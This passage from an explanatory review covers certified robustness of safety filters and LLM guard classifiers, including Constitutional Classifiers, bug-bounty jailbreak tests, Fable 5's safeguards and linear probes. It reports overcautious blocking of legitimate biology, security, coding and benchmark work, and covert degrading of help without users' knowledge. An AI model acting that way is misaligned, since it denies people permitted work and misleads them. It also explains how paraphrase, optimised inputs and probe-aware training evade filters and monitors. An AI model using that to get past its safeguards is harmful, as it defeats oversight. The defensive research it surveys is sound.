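Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector with suitable features. The detector's own verdict can serve as the feature. If no allowed change can turn "malicious" into "harmless", allowed changes can only raise that feature or leave it the same. A monotone detector therefore need not perform worse than any other robust detector, provided that developers can find the right features.

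They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. They compared a standard set of several thousand features with 40 features they chose because attackers can't easily reduce them. The table shows the AUROC on unaltered programs and the share of the 200 programs that no attack got past the detector.

| Detector | Standard features, AUROC | Standard features, withstood | Chosen features, AUROC | Chosen features, withstood |
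|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |

With the standard features, the monotone network was less robust than the ordinary one, because the attacks could lower some of those features. With the chosen features, the ordinary network withstood every attack in the test and was far more accurate than the monotone one. But its robustness is not guaranteed, so a stronger attack might fool it.

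Richer features can also reduce what a detector gives up for a guarantee. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware that can use features absent from its training data. A general text encoder turns the name of each feature, such as a permission or a function call, into a list of numbers, and a small network condenses that list to 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value across the app's features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but can't lower it, so it can't lower the total. The small network can have negative weights without breaking this guarantee because it processes each feature separately.

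The team compared the detectors over 30 months of new apps, with attackers who could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code. None of five kinds of attack fooled a monotone detector, while the strongest attack fooled all but one of the ordinary detectors at least 95 percent of the time. The final constraint reduced MalSets' F1 score on unaltered apps from 48.1 percent to 38.4 percent, a loss of about a fifth. Three older kinds of detector lost more when made monotone. A linear detector lost 23 percent of its F1 score, boosted trees lost 37 percent and a neural network lost 65 percent. A version of that network with non-negative weights only in its last layer had no protection, because its earlier layers could still have negative weights.

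Herzog and colleagues also measured how often a monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging a harmless one. This happens when the harmless app contains every feature of the malicious one. Their figures suggest that it affects 32 percent of malware when the detector uses the usual 10,000 features, but only 3 percent when it uses every feature. The same happens in the lock example, where the harmless request about a shed contains both telling words from the question about a stranger's car. A text filter with more specific features, such as whole phrases, would have fewer such conflicts, but an attacker could also break up those features more easily.

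Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, began with a monotone classifier whose weights were strictly non-negative, then loosened the restriction to regain accuracy. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone classifiers to logs of a running program, where each new line can only raise the score. The same property would suit a filter that scores an answer as it streams, since later text could never bring the score back below the threshold.

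### One code for many spellings

A monotone filter gives no protection against misspelling, which removes the words that would flag a message. Developers can address this by treating different spellings of a word as the same feature. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word with a code before classification, and many words and misspellings share a code. If every allowed misspelling of a message produces the same codes, the classifier, however complex, gives the same answer for all of them.

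In this threat model, the attacker can make one change inside each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 allowed versions, far too many to test one by one. But those versions produce only a few sequences of codes, and running the classifier on each sequence gives the exact robust accuracy. A search for successful attacks gives only an upper limit.

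The difficulty is that real words can share a misspelling. Dropping one letter turns both "lock" and "look" into "lok". If "lock" and "look" have different codes, "lok" can match only one of them, and a misspelling can change the code of the other. If they share a code, the filter can't tell *pick a lock* from *pick a look*. Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability, which means that misspellings don't change the code, and fidelity, which means that different words keep different codes. They measure them by

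$$\text{Stab}=-\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|,\qquad \text{Fid}=-\sum_w \rho(w)\,\|v_w-\mu_w\|_2^2$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is how common the word $w$ is, and $|B(w)|$ is the number of different codes that its allowed spellings can receive. The vector $v_w$ has a 1 in the position for $w$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_w$ is the average vector of all the words that share its code, weighted by how common they are. Fidelity falls sharply when two common words share a code, but hardly at all when a rare word shares a code with a common one. The balanced version of the method groups words to maximize $\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the most stable codes.

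The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The accuracy under attack is exact for the two kinds of code and an upper limit for the other classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | At most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on misspelled copies as well | 83.1% | At most 12.2% |
| BERT after a spelling corrector | 78.2% | At most 35.3% |
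| BERT with the most stable codes | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The balanced codes lower clean accuracy by 10 points. As $\gamma$ rises, clean accuracy improves, but the gap between clean and robust accuracy widens. Robust accuracy therefore peaks at an intermediate $\gamma$.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how many real words the allowed changes can turn into other real words. When the attacker could only rearrange the inner letters of each word, BERT's accuracy fell to 15.7 percent or lower, while BERT with codes for this attack kept a robust accuracy of 81.4 percent. Few common words differ only in the order of their inner letters, so few have to share a code. Deleting all spaces, which helped the character-based hate-speech detectors, sacrifices little accuracy for a similar reason.

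The codes wouldn't necessarily help with *p1ck a l0ck*, because the guarantee covers letters but not digits. A developer could add digits to the allowed changes, but each addition may force more words to share a code. Cleaning up text with a language model serves the same purpose as these codes and worked well in the rumour test, but it has no guarantee.

### Erasing tokens and checking again

An attacker may leave a harmful request intact and add a string of tokens that makes the filter miss it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense called erase-and-check. If the attacker can add text only at the end, the procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$. An ordinary safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the procedure flags the prompt if the filter flags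 any of them.

The guarantee follows directly. Let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and suppose an attacker appends a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. When the procedure removes exactly as many tokens as $\alpha$ contains, what remains is $P$, and the filter flags it. So for any collection of harmful prompts,

$$\text{share of attacked prompts flagged}\;\ge\;\text{share of original prompts the filter flags}$$

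This guarantee covers every possible string of that length, so developers can work out the guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter on unaltered harmful prompts. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, detected 92 percent of such prompts, and a fine-tuned DistilBERT detected all 120 in its test. The underlying filter doesn't have to be robust. Without the procedure, an attack with 12 calculated tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

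The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For a prompt that is 40 tokens long after the attack, protecting against 20 added tokens requires the following numbers of checks.

| Where the attacker may add 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 619 billion |

To cover up to $d$ added tokens, the filter needs a number of checks that grows in proportion to $d$ if the tokens are at the end, to $nd$ if they form one block in a prompt of $n$ tokens, and to about $n^d$ if they are scattered. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover only 6 scattered ones.

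Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with a probability of 0.1 percent, independently of the others, 21 checks would produce false alarms on 2 percent of harmless prompts and 611 checks on 46 percent. The real increase is smaller because the versions of a prompt are similar, so the filter's errors overlap. The procedure passed 97 percent of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the procedure had to check every possible block. DistilBERT still passed 98.3 percent (118 of 120 prompts), probably because the team had trained it on shortened harmless prompts. Its false alarm rate of 1.7 percent would still be high for a deployed filter. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, had a target of 0.1 percent.

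Even with a perfect filter, the procedure would raise some false alarms. Removing the last word of *How do I make a bomb shelter?* leaves a request for a bomb, so the procedure has to flag the full question, because an attacker could have added the last word. Monotone filters have the same problem, because innocent context cannot lower the score they give to a harmful-looking phrase.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random selection of the shortened versions. When it checked 30 percent of them, the procedure caught more than 90 percent of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but this faster variant has no guarantee.

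### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing protects against scattered changes with less computation. The filter classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and uses the majority result. Suppose each copy keeps a random tenth of the words. If an attacker replaces one word, only about 10 percent of the copies contain the replacement, so the share of copies flagged can change by at most about 10 percentage points. A text that was flagged in 65 percent of its copies would still be flagged in most of them. But the filter has to recognise harm from a tenth of the text, which makes it less accurate.

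*CERT-ED* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to attacks that insert, delete and replace parts of a text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses smoothing to protect a language model's answers, and measures the guarantee by the number of token edits it covers.

Some guarantees also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed in the string the attacker added. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) weakens this assumption by allowing the attack to still work with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Developers have to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, so the guarantee might not hold for new kinds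 of attack.

### Limits on the effect of each edit

A bound on the Lipschitz constant can also give a guarantee. If the correct label leads by a margin $g$, and one edit can change that lead by at most $G$, the label stays the same for any number of edits below $g/G$. For images, developers usually measure changes with a norm, which requires inputs of a fixed length. Text varies in length and changes in whole characters, so in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) count the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. They bound the effect of an edit on each layer of a convolutional network, multiply the bounds, and train the network to keep the product small.

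Calculating the guarantee then takes only one run of the classifier, which makes the method at least 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. But the guarantees are weak. On a task that sorts news stories by topic, the network was provably correct on 38.8 percent of texts after any one-character edit, and on 13.9 percent after any two. The true robust accuracy could be higher, since multiplying the layers' bounds can greatly overstate the effect of an edit. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the method as a way to apply Lipschitz bounds to text.

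Even with better bounds, a filter whose output stays the same after any one-letter edit could not distinguish the question about a bomb from the one about a bombe.

### Changes outside the guarantee

None of these guarantees covers paraphrase. Suppose an attacker replaces *How do I pick a lock on my neighbour's door?* with *How can I open my neighbour's front door without a key?* The new question lacks the words "pick" and "lock", so the monotone filter in the earlier example gives it a score of 1 and allows it. The other guarantees do not apply either, because the new question's words have different codes from the original ones, erasing tokens from it never produces the original question, and the two questions are far more than two edits apart. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) makes the general point that a certificate offers no protection when the harm lies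 in the meaning of the whole prompt and not in a removable part.

Developers can't add paraphrase to the list of allowed changes, because nobody can list every way to reword a request. Jones and colleagues expect codes could easily cover synonyms but consider rearranged sentences harder. Assigning the same code to every text with the same meaning would require a model that understands language, and such a model can make mistakes.

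Malware has to keep working, which limits what its author can remove, but people can make the same request in completely different words. This difference may help explain why guarantees have spread further in malware detection than in text filtering. Apart from keyword lists, there seems to be no public account of a company using any of these designs in a safety filter for a language model.

A guarantee can still make attacks it doesn't cover harder. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that training a detector to withstand certain changes to a document also made evasion harder for attackers who could make other changes. Fleshman and colleagues similarly argue that a monotone spam filter is worthwhile because it blocks the easiest attack, padding a message, so spammers have to rewrite their messages instead.

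## What does robustness cost in false alarms?

An operator can make almost any filter harder to fool by lowering its threshold, because disguising a harmful request usually doesn't reduce its score to the level of an ordinary one. But a lower threshold also causes more false alarms. Designs with robustness guarantees, such as monotone filters, have a similar drawback, but a threshold lets the operator choose how many false alarms to accept.

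### Why rare harm makes the price high

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The filter wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges a day. Even if it catches all 100 harmful ones, only about one flag in eleven is correct. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it wrongly flags about 10,000 exchanges a day, and about one flag in a hundred is correct.

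In general, if $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

When harm is rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless $f$ is about as small as $\pi$. In the example, even a filter that misses nothing needs a false positive rate of 0.01 percent for half of its flags to be right.

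The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. If an employee spends five minutes on each one, 1,000 false alarms a day take 83 hours of work. If the system blocks the exchange, the false alarm harms the user. In a cascade like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a harmful exchange and $C_F$ the cost of flagging a harmless one. If an exchange is harmful with probability $p$, flagging it is worthwhile when $p\,C_M>(1-p)\,C_F$, which means

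$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. This rule assumes the filter's score is an accurate probability. Disguised attacks get scores that are too low, so an operator who expects them has a reason to set the threshold even lower.

### What a weaker filter adds

A filter that is worse at separating harmful text from harmless text raises more false alarms to catch the same share of harm. In this invented example, each filter's scores on harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores on harmful exchanges have the same spread but average 5 for the stronger filter and 4 for the weaker one. Disguising a harmful exchange lowers its score by 1 under either filter.

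| Filter and requests | Caught with 1,000 false flags a day | False flags a day needed to catch 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filter, plain requests | 97% | 1,000 |
| Stronger filter, disguised requests | 82% | 18,000 |
| Weaker filter, plain requests | 82% | 18,000 |
| Weaker filter, disguised requests | 46% | 138,000 |

The weaker filter does as well on plain requests as the stronger one does on disguised requests. So even if the disguise had no effect on the weaker filter, it would only match the stronger one on disguised requests. A simple filter can be much less sensitive to alteration than a complex one and still be the worse choice at the false positive rate an operator can accept.

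Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic classifiers of five sizes from one model family on the same amount of data. At fixed limits on false positives, the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. With robustness fixed at 20 percent, they also generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. A deployed filter needs far more robustness than that, so it is uncertain how much a larger classifier would reduce false alarms at a realistic setting.

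### A story filter with a very low threshold

An early experiment suggested that a very strict filter could have almost no drawbacks. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block sentences from a story generator if they described a character being injured. The generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story as input and produced a fourth. If the classifier, an encoder with 304 million parameters, rejected the sentence, the generator produced another.

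The team at Redwood Research wanted the lowest threshold that didn't noticeably spoil the stories. Contractors compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, and if they preferred the filtered ones 50 percent of the time, filtering did no damage. The team chose the lowest threshold that kept this rate above 48 percent, allowing for sampling error. These thresholds were between 0.17 and 0.21 percent, so the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of describing an injury.

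At these thresholds, each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 texts describing injuries in a set of about 100,000 new texts. The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless text, yet contractors preferred the filtered sentences 49 to 50 percent of the time. The false alarms did little damage because the generator could write another sentence that was just as good. A person whose question is blocked has no such substitute, and on a service with a million exchanges a day, the same false positive rate would block about 250,000 of them.

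Ziegler and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. They trained it on failures contractors found by hand, paraphrases of those failures, and failures contractors found with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a new failure.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
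|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The false positive rate was 25.5 percent before and 24.5 percent after, so the extra resistance did not increase false alarms. The gain was modest, though, since one person with the tool still needed less than half an hour to fool the classifier. The contractors' later finds tended to be borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that a character had died, but the researchers used the tool themselves and still got plainly described injuries past the final classifier. They credited much of the system's reliability on ordinary text to the strict threshold, and left open whether such a threshold would be acceptable for other tasks.

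### Classifiers trained from written rules

In January 2025, Anthropic faced the question of false alarms in a chatbot with its first Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, restricted content included acquiring and purifying certain chemicals, while permitted content included school chemistry and the properties of household products.

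A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team discarded accidental refusals, then made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the bug-bounty system, another model also generated new attacks. The prompt and answer classifiers were language models that the team fine-tuned on these examples and ordinary harmless text. The prompt classifier also learned to block attempts to set up a code that the answer classifier couldn't read.

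Because the answer classifier scores the text after every token, a single high score anywhere in a long harmless answer causes a false alarm. To discourage such spikes, the team trained the classifier on a mixture of its current score and its highest score so far:

$$p_T=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_T)+\omega\max_{\tau\le T}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $\sigma(z_T)$ is the estimated probability of harm after token $T$. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, because training on the maximum alone can be unstable.

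The permitted categories affected robustness as well as false alarms. When the team left out the synthetic harmless examples, the classifier detected far fewer jailbreaks at the same false-positive limits. A classifier that identifies harmless text more precisely gives it lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold without flagging more of it.

### The bug bounty and the 44 percent

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

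The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44 percent of traffic from Anthropic's chatbot. The team had put robustness ahead of everything else. The bounty therefore showed that a filter could withstand thousands of hours of attack if it was allowed to refuse nearly half of ordinary traffic.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's standard of success because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The results partly support his objection, since nine reports included answers to more than six questions with at least half the normal detail. Sharma and colleagues reply that dangerous projects have many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They also found that many of the high-scoring answers scored well because they were long, with much tangential detail, and so exploited the grading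 more than the classifiers.

### The version with 0.38 points more refusals

For a more practical version, the team wrote rules covering only chemical weapons, added many more permitted categories and training examples, and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives, such as a rise of at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

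In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, a rise that small could be due to chance. The classifiers also raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7 percent. They cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

These small fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, refused a smaller share of harmless traffic and needed less computation. Training mattered more than size, as it did for some of the released guard models.

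The drop from 44 percent to 0.38 points overstates the progress, because the later rules covered a much narrower subject. When the team applied the improved method to the bounty's subject, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74 percent. That system also stopped more of the sampled bounty attacks than the prototype had. But participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the test was static and favoured the new system.

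An average over all traffic also hides which users get the most false alarms. The classifiers blocked 3.4 percent of users' conversations about chemistry, on top of the 3.6 percent that the model itself refused. They flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those from GPQA, a set of questions that challenge experts. The team attributed this to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry. A filter with less capacity would probably have more trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

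In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automated grader gave participants instant feedback, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also didn't update the classifiers during the week, though it could do so in normal use.

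### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made the same trade-off on a much larger scale when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It set the classifiers to be cautious, and said they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. When a classifier triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

That figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of exchanges, so it isn't a false positive rate. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of exchanges at random, about 5 percent of sessions with 50 exchanges would contain a false flag.

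Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic redeployed the model with this classifier on 1 July.

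The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say by how much. Anthropic lists debugging among the activities its classifiers aren't meant to block. It said the technique had given attackers little, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Users therefore got more false alarms mostly in exchange for protection at the edge of the safety margin. The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

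In biology, by contrast, the restrictions loosened. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, but the retrained classifier of 7 August cut diverted requests by about 85 percent. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

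A similar change came in cybersecurity a month later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. A drop in blocked requests can therefore mean that a classifier has become more accurate, that the operator now allows more, or both.

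Anthropic also began to offer the same model with looser safeguards to vetted life scientists and security professionals. If one request in a million from vetted scientists is harmful, instead of one in 10,000, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent raises about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. A higher threshold therefore makes sense for them. This argument depends on the vetting, because an impostor who passes it faces a weaker filter.

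### Is the price worth paying?

Anthropic defends strict filters on the grounds that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. Its own tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Skilled attackers can also make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company adds that the alternative to a broad block was to delay the model's release for weeks or months, which would have denied it to everyone.

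Many people whose work the filters block disagree. Mike Famulare, a disease researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that harmless requests in Claude Code were being switched to the weaker model, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the filters, which they described as reacting to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers are AI models, but a classifier with a wide safety margin can seem much like a keyword filter to a user whose whole field falls within that margin.

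Strict filters also hinder independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt.

The two sides differ partly over the ratio $C_M/C_F$. Someone who thinks a single miss could contribute to a pandemic will accept thousands of false alarms to prevent it. But blocking a vaccine researcher may also lead to deaths, in which case $C_F$ is much larger than the annoyance of a refused question. They also differ over how much harm a block prevents, which depends on what an attacker could get from other models. Anthropic's announcements give percentage cuts in blocked requests but not the number of dangerous requests the filters stopped, so outsiders can't work out how many false alarms there were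 for each dangerous request stopped.

Agreement is even harder when the harm is less direct. Fable 5 also had safeguards against requests to help develop advanced AI models. At first, these reduced the quality of its help without the user's knowledge. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the interventions visible. It told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions protect the US and its allies' lead in advanced chips and software, and that they don't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

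## How robust are linear probes, and why are they paired with larger classifiers?

A filter must interpret language well to raise few false alarms, so developers usually run a second language model alongside the one they want to protect. A linear probe avoids most of this extra computation because it reuses the protected model's activations.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The probe has one weight for each number, and it gives token $t$, with activations $h_t$, the score

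$$z_t=w^\top h_t+b$$

As in logistic regression on word counts, developers learn the weights from labelled texts. They leave the guarded model unchanged. The simplest way to score a whole text of $T$ tokens is to average:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t=w^\top\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\Big)+b$$

The right-hand side shows that averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average activations. Developers can therefore train the probe quickly, using one list of numbers per text.

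Averaging token scores works badly when the harmful part of a text is short. Suppose every token of a 20-token harmful request scores 4 and every token of ordinary program code scores −1. The request alone averages 4. With 80 tokens of code after it, the average is 0, and with 980 tokens it is −0.9, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

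### A linear rule on top of a nonlinear network

If attackers could change the activations directly, the worst-case formula for linear classifiers would apply to a probe exactly. They can change only the text, though, and the network that turns text into activations is far from linear. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for text $x$, and let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between two texts, for example the number of edits. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, the change in the probe's score satisfies

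$$|s(x')-s(x)|\le \|w\|_2\,\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2\le \|w\|_2\,L\,d(x,x')$$

Regularising the probe changes only $w$, not the constant $L$, which depends on the underlying network. Suppose $\|w\|_2=1$ and a harmful text scores 2 above the threshold. An attacker needs at least four edits if each can move the activations by at most 0.5, but a single edit might be enough if it can move them by 10. There don't seem to be useful bounds on $L$ for large language models, since multiplying the bounds for dozens of layers gives an enormous number. A probe's linearity therefore gives no practical guarantee of robustness.

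The network can also make a probe more robust than a word-count filter. If it gives *p1ck a l0ck* nearly the same activations as *pick a lock*, the misspelling barely changes the probe's score. A change in the activations affects the score only through its component along $w$. Because the guarded model must still interpret a disguised request, its activations should retain some information about the meaning, although not necessarily along $w$.

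Researchers have defeated probes with optimised inputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained against a fixed probe also soon evade it, whether or not the probe is linear.

### Probes against separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much a filter can gain from another model's activations. They trained probes and separate classifiers to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that human attackers had written against other classifiers. The team scored each filter by how many harmful prompts it caught at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent.

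They tried three kinds of probe. The mean probe averages over all tokens. The moving-average probe converts each token's score to a probability $p_t$, computes

$$m_t=\tfrac12\,p_t+\tfrac12\,m_{t-1}$$

after every token, and takes the highest value of $m_t$ as the score for the prompt. A short harmful passage can raise that maximum however much harmless text surrounds it. The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it seeks harmful biological information, and reads only the activations at the last token. The team also made a copy of the model's final layer and retrained that copy as a classifier.

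| Filter | Computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | About 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | About 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Retrained final layer | About 4% | Slightly better than a separate classifier that costs 25% |

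Most of the compute figures for the reused activations are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its model details confidential. But even rough figures show that a simple rule applied to a large model's activations can outperform a separate language model.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. Unexpectedly, the partly retrained classifiers did as well on the test set as fully retrained models that had lower loss on prompts similar to the training data. The team thinks that building on a larger model helped the partly retrained classifiers generalise to unfamiliar prompts. If so, the filter benefited from the capacity of layers that were not retrained.

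The probes were also good at screening. If a first stage costs $c_1$ and passes a share $f$ of harmless prompts to a second stage that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1 percent of the guarded model's compute and passes 5 percent of prompts to a second stage that uses as much compute as the guarded model, the total is 5.1 percent. In the experiment, screening with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. The two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, apparently because the first stage removed more of the large classifier's false alarms than its correct detections.

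A cascade also gives attackers an easier target, since a prompt that the probe clears never reaches the larger classifier. The experiment couldn't measure this risk because the human attackers had worked against different classifiers on different models and knew nothing about the probes.

### Training a probe to follow an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested the probe as part of a complete system that people tried to attack. The probe had to score an answer while it streamed to the user, which complicated training because each label applied to a whole exchange. For example, two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one might go on to describe how to make a nerve agent. If every token carries the label of its exchange, the probe learns to give the shared paragraph a 50 percent chance of being harmful.

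Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a block:

$$\bar z_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

They also gave more weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. With $\ell$ for the ordinary classification loss and $y$ for the label, the loss for an exchange is

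$$\sum_t v_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad v_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

If an exchange has averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, the last position gets about 99 percent of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can treat a harmless beginning as harmless. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the loss comes from the false peak at the end, and training lowers it. The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers discouraged such peaks by training on the highest score so far.

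The team trained the probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two separate classifiers, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of that size. Each of the three had its threshold set so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. The team tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

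The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4 percent, lower than for the smaller classifier and almost as low as for Haiku. Probes on fewer layers did consistently worse, and so did probes without the averaging or the weighting. The comparison favours the probe, however, because nobody had designed the attacks against it, and because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though refusal rates on general chat were equal.

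### Why their errors differ

Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in two scores have the same variance, 1, and a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average then has a variance of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance only to 0.95. At 0.3, it reduces it to 0.65.

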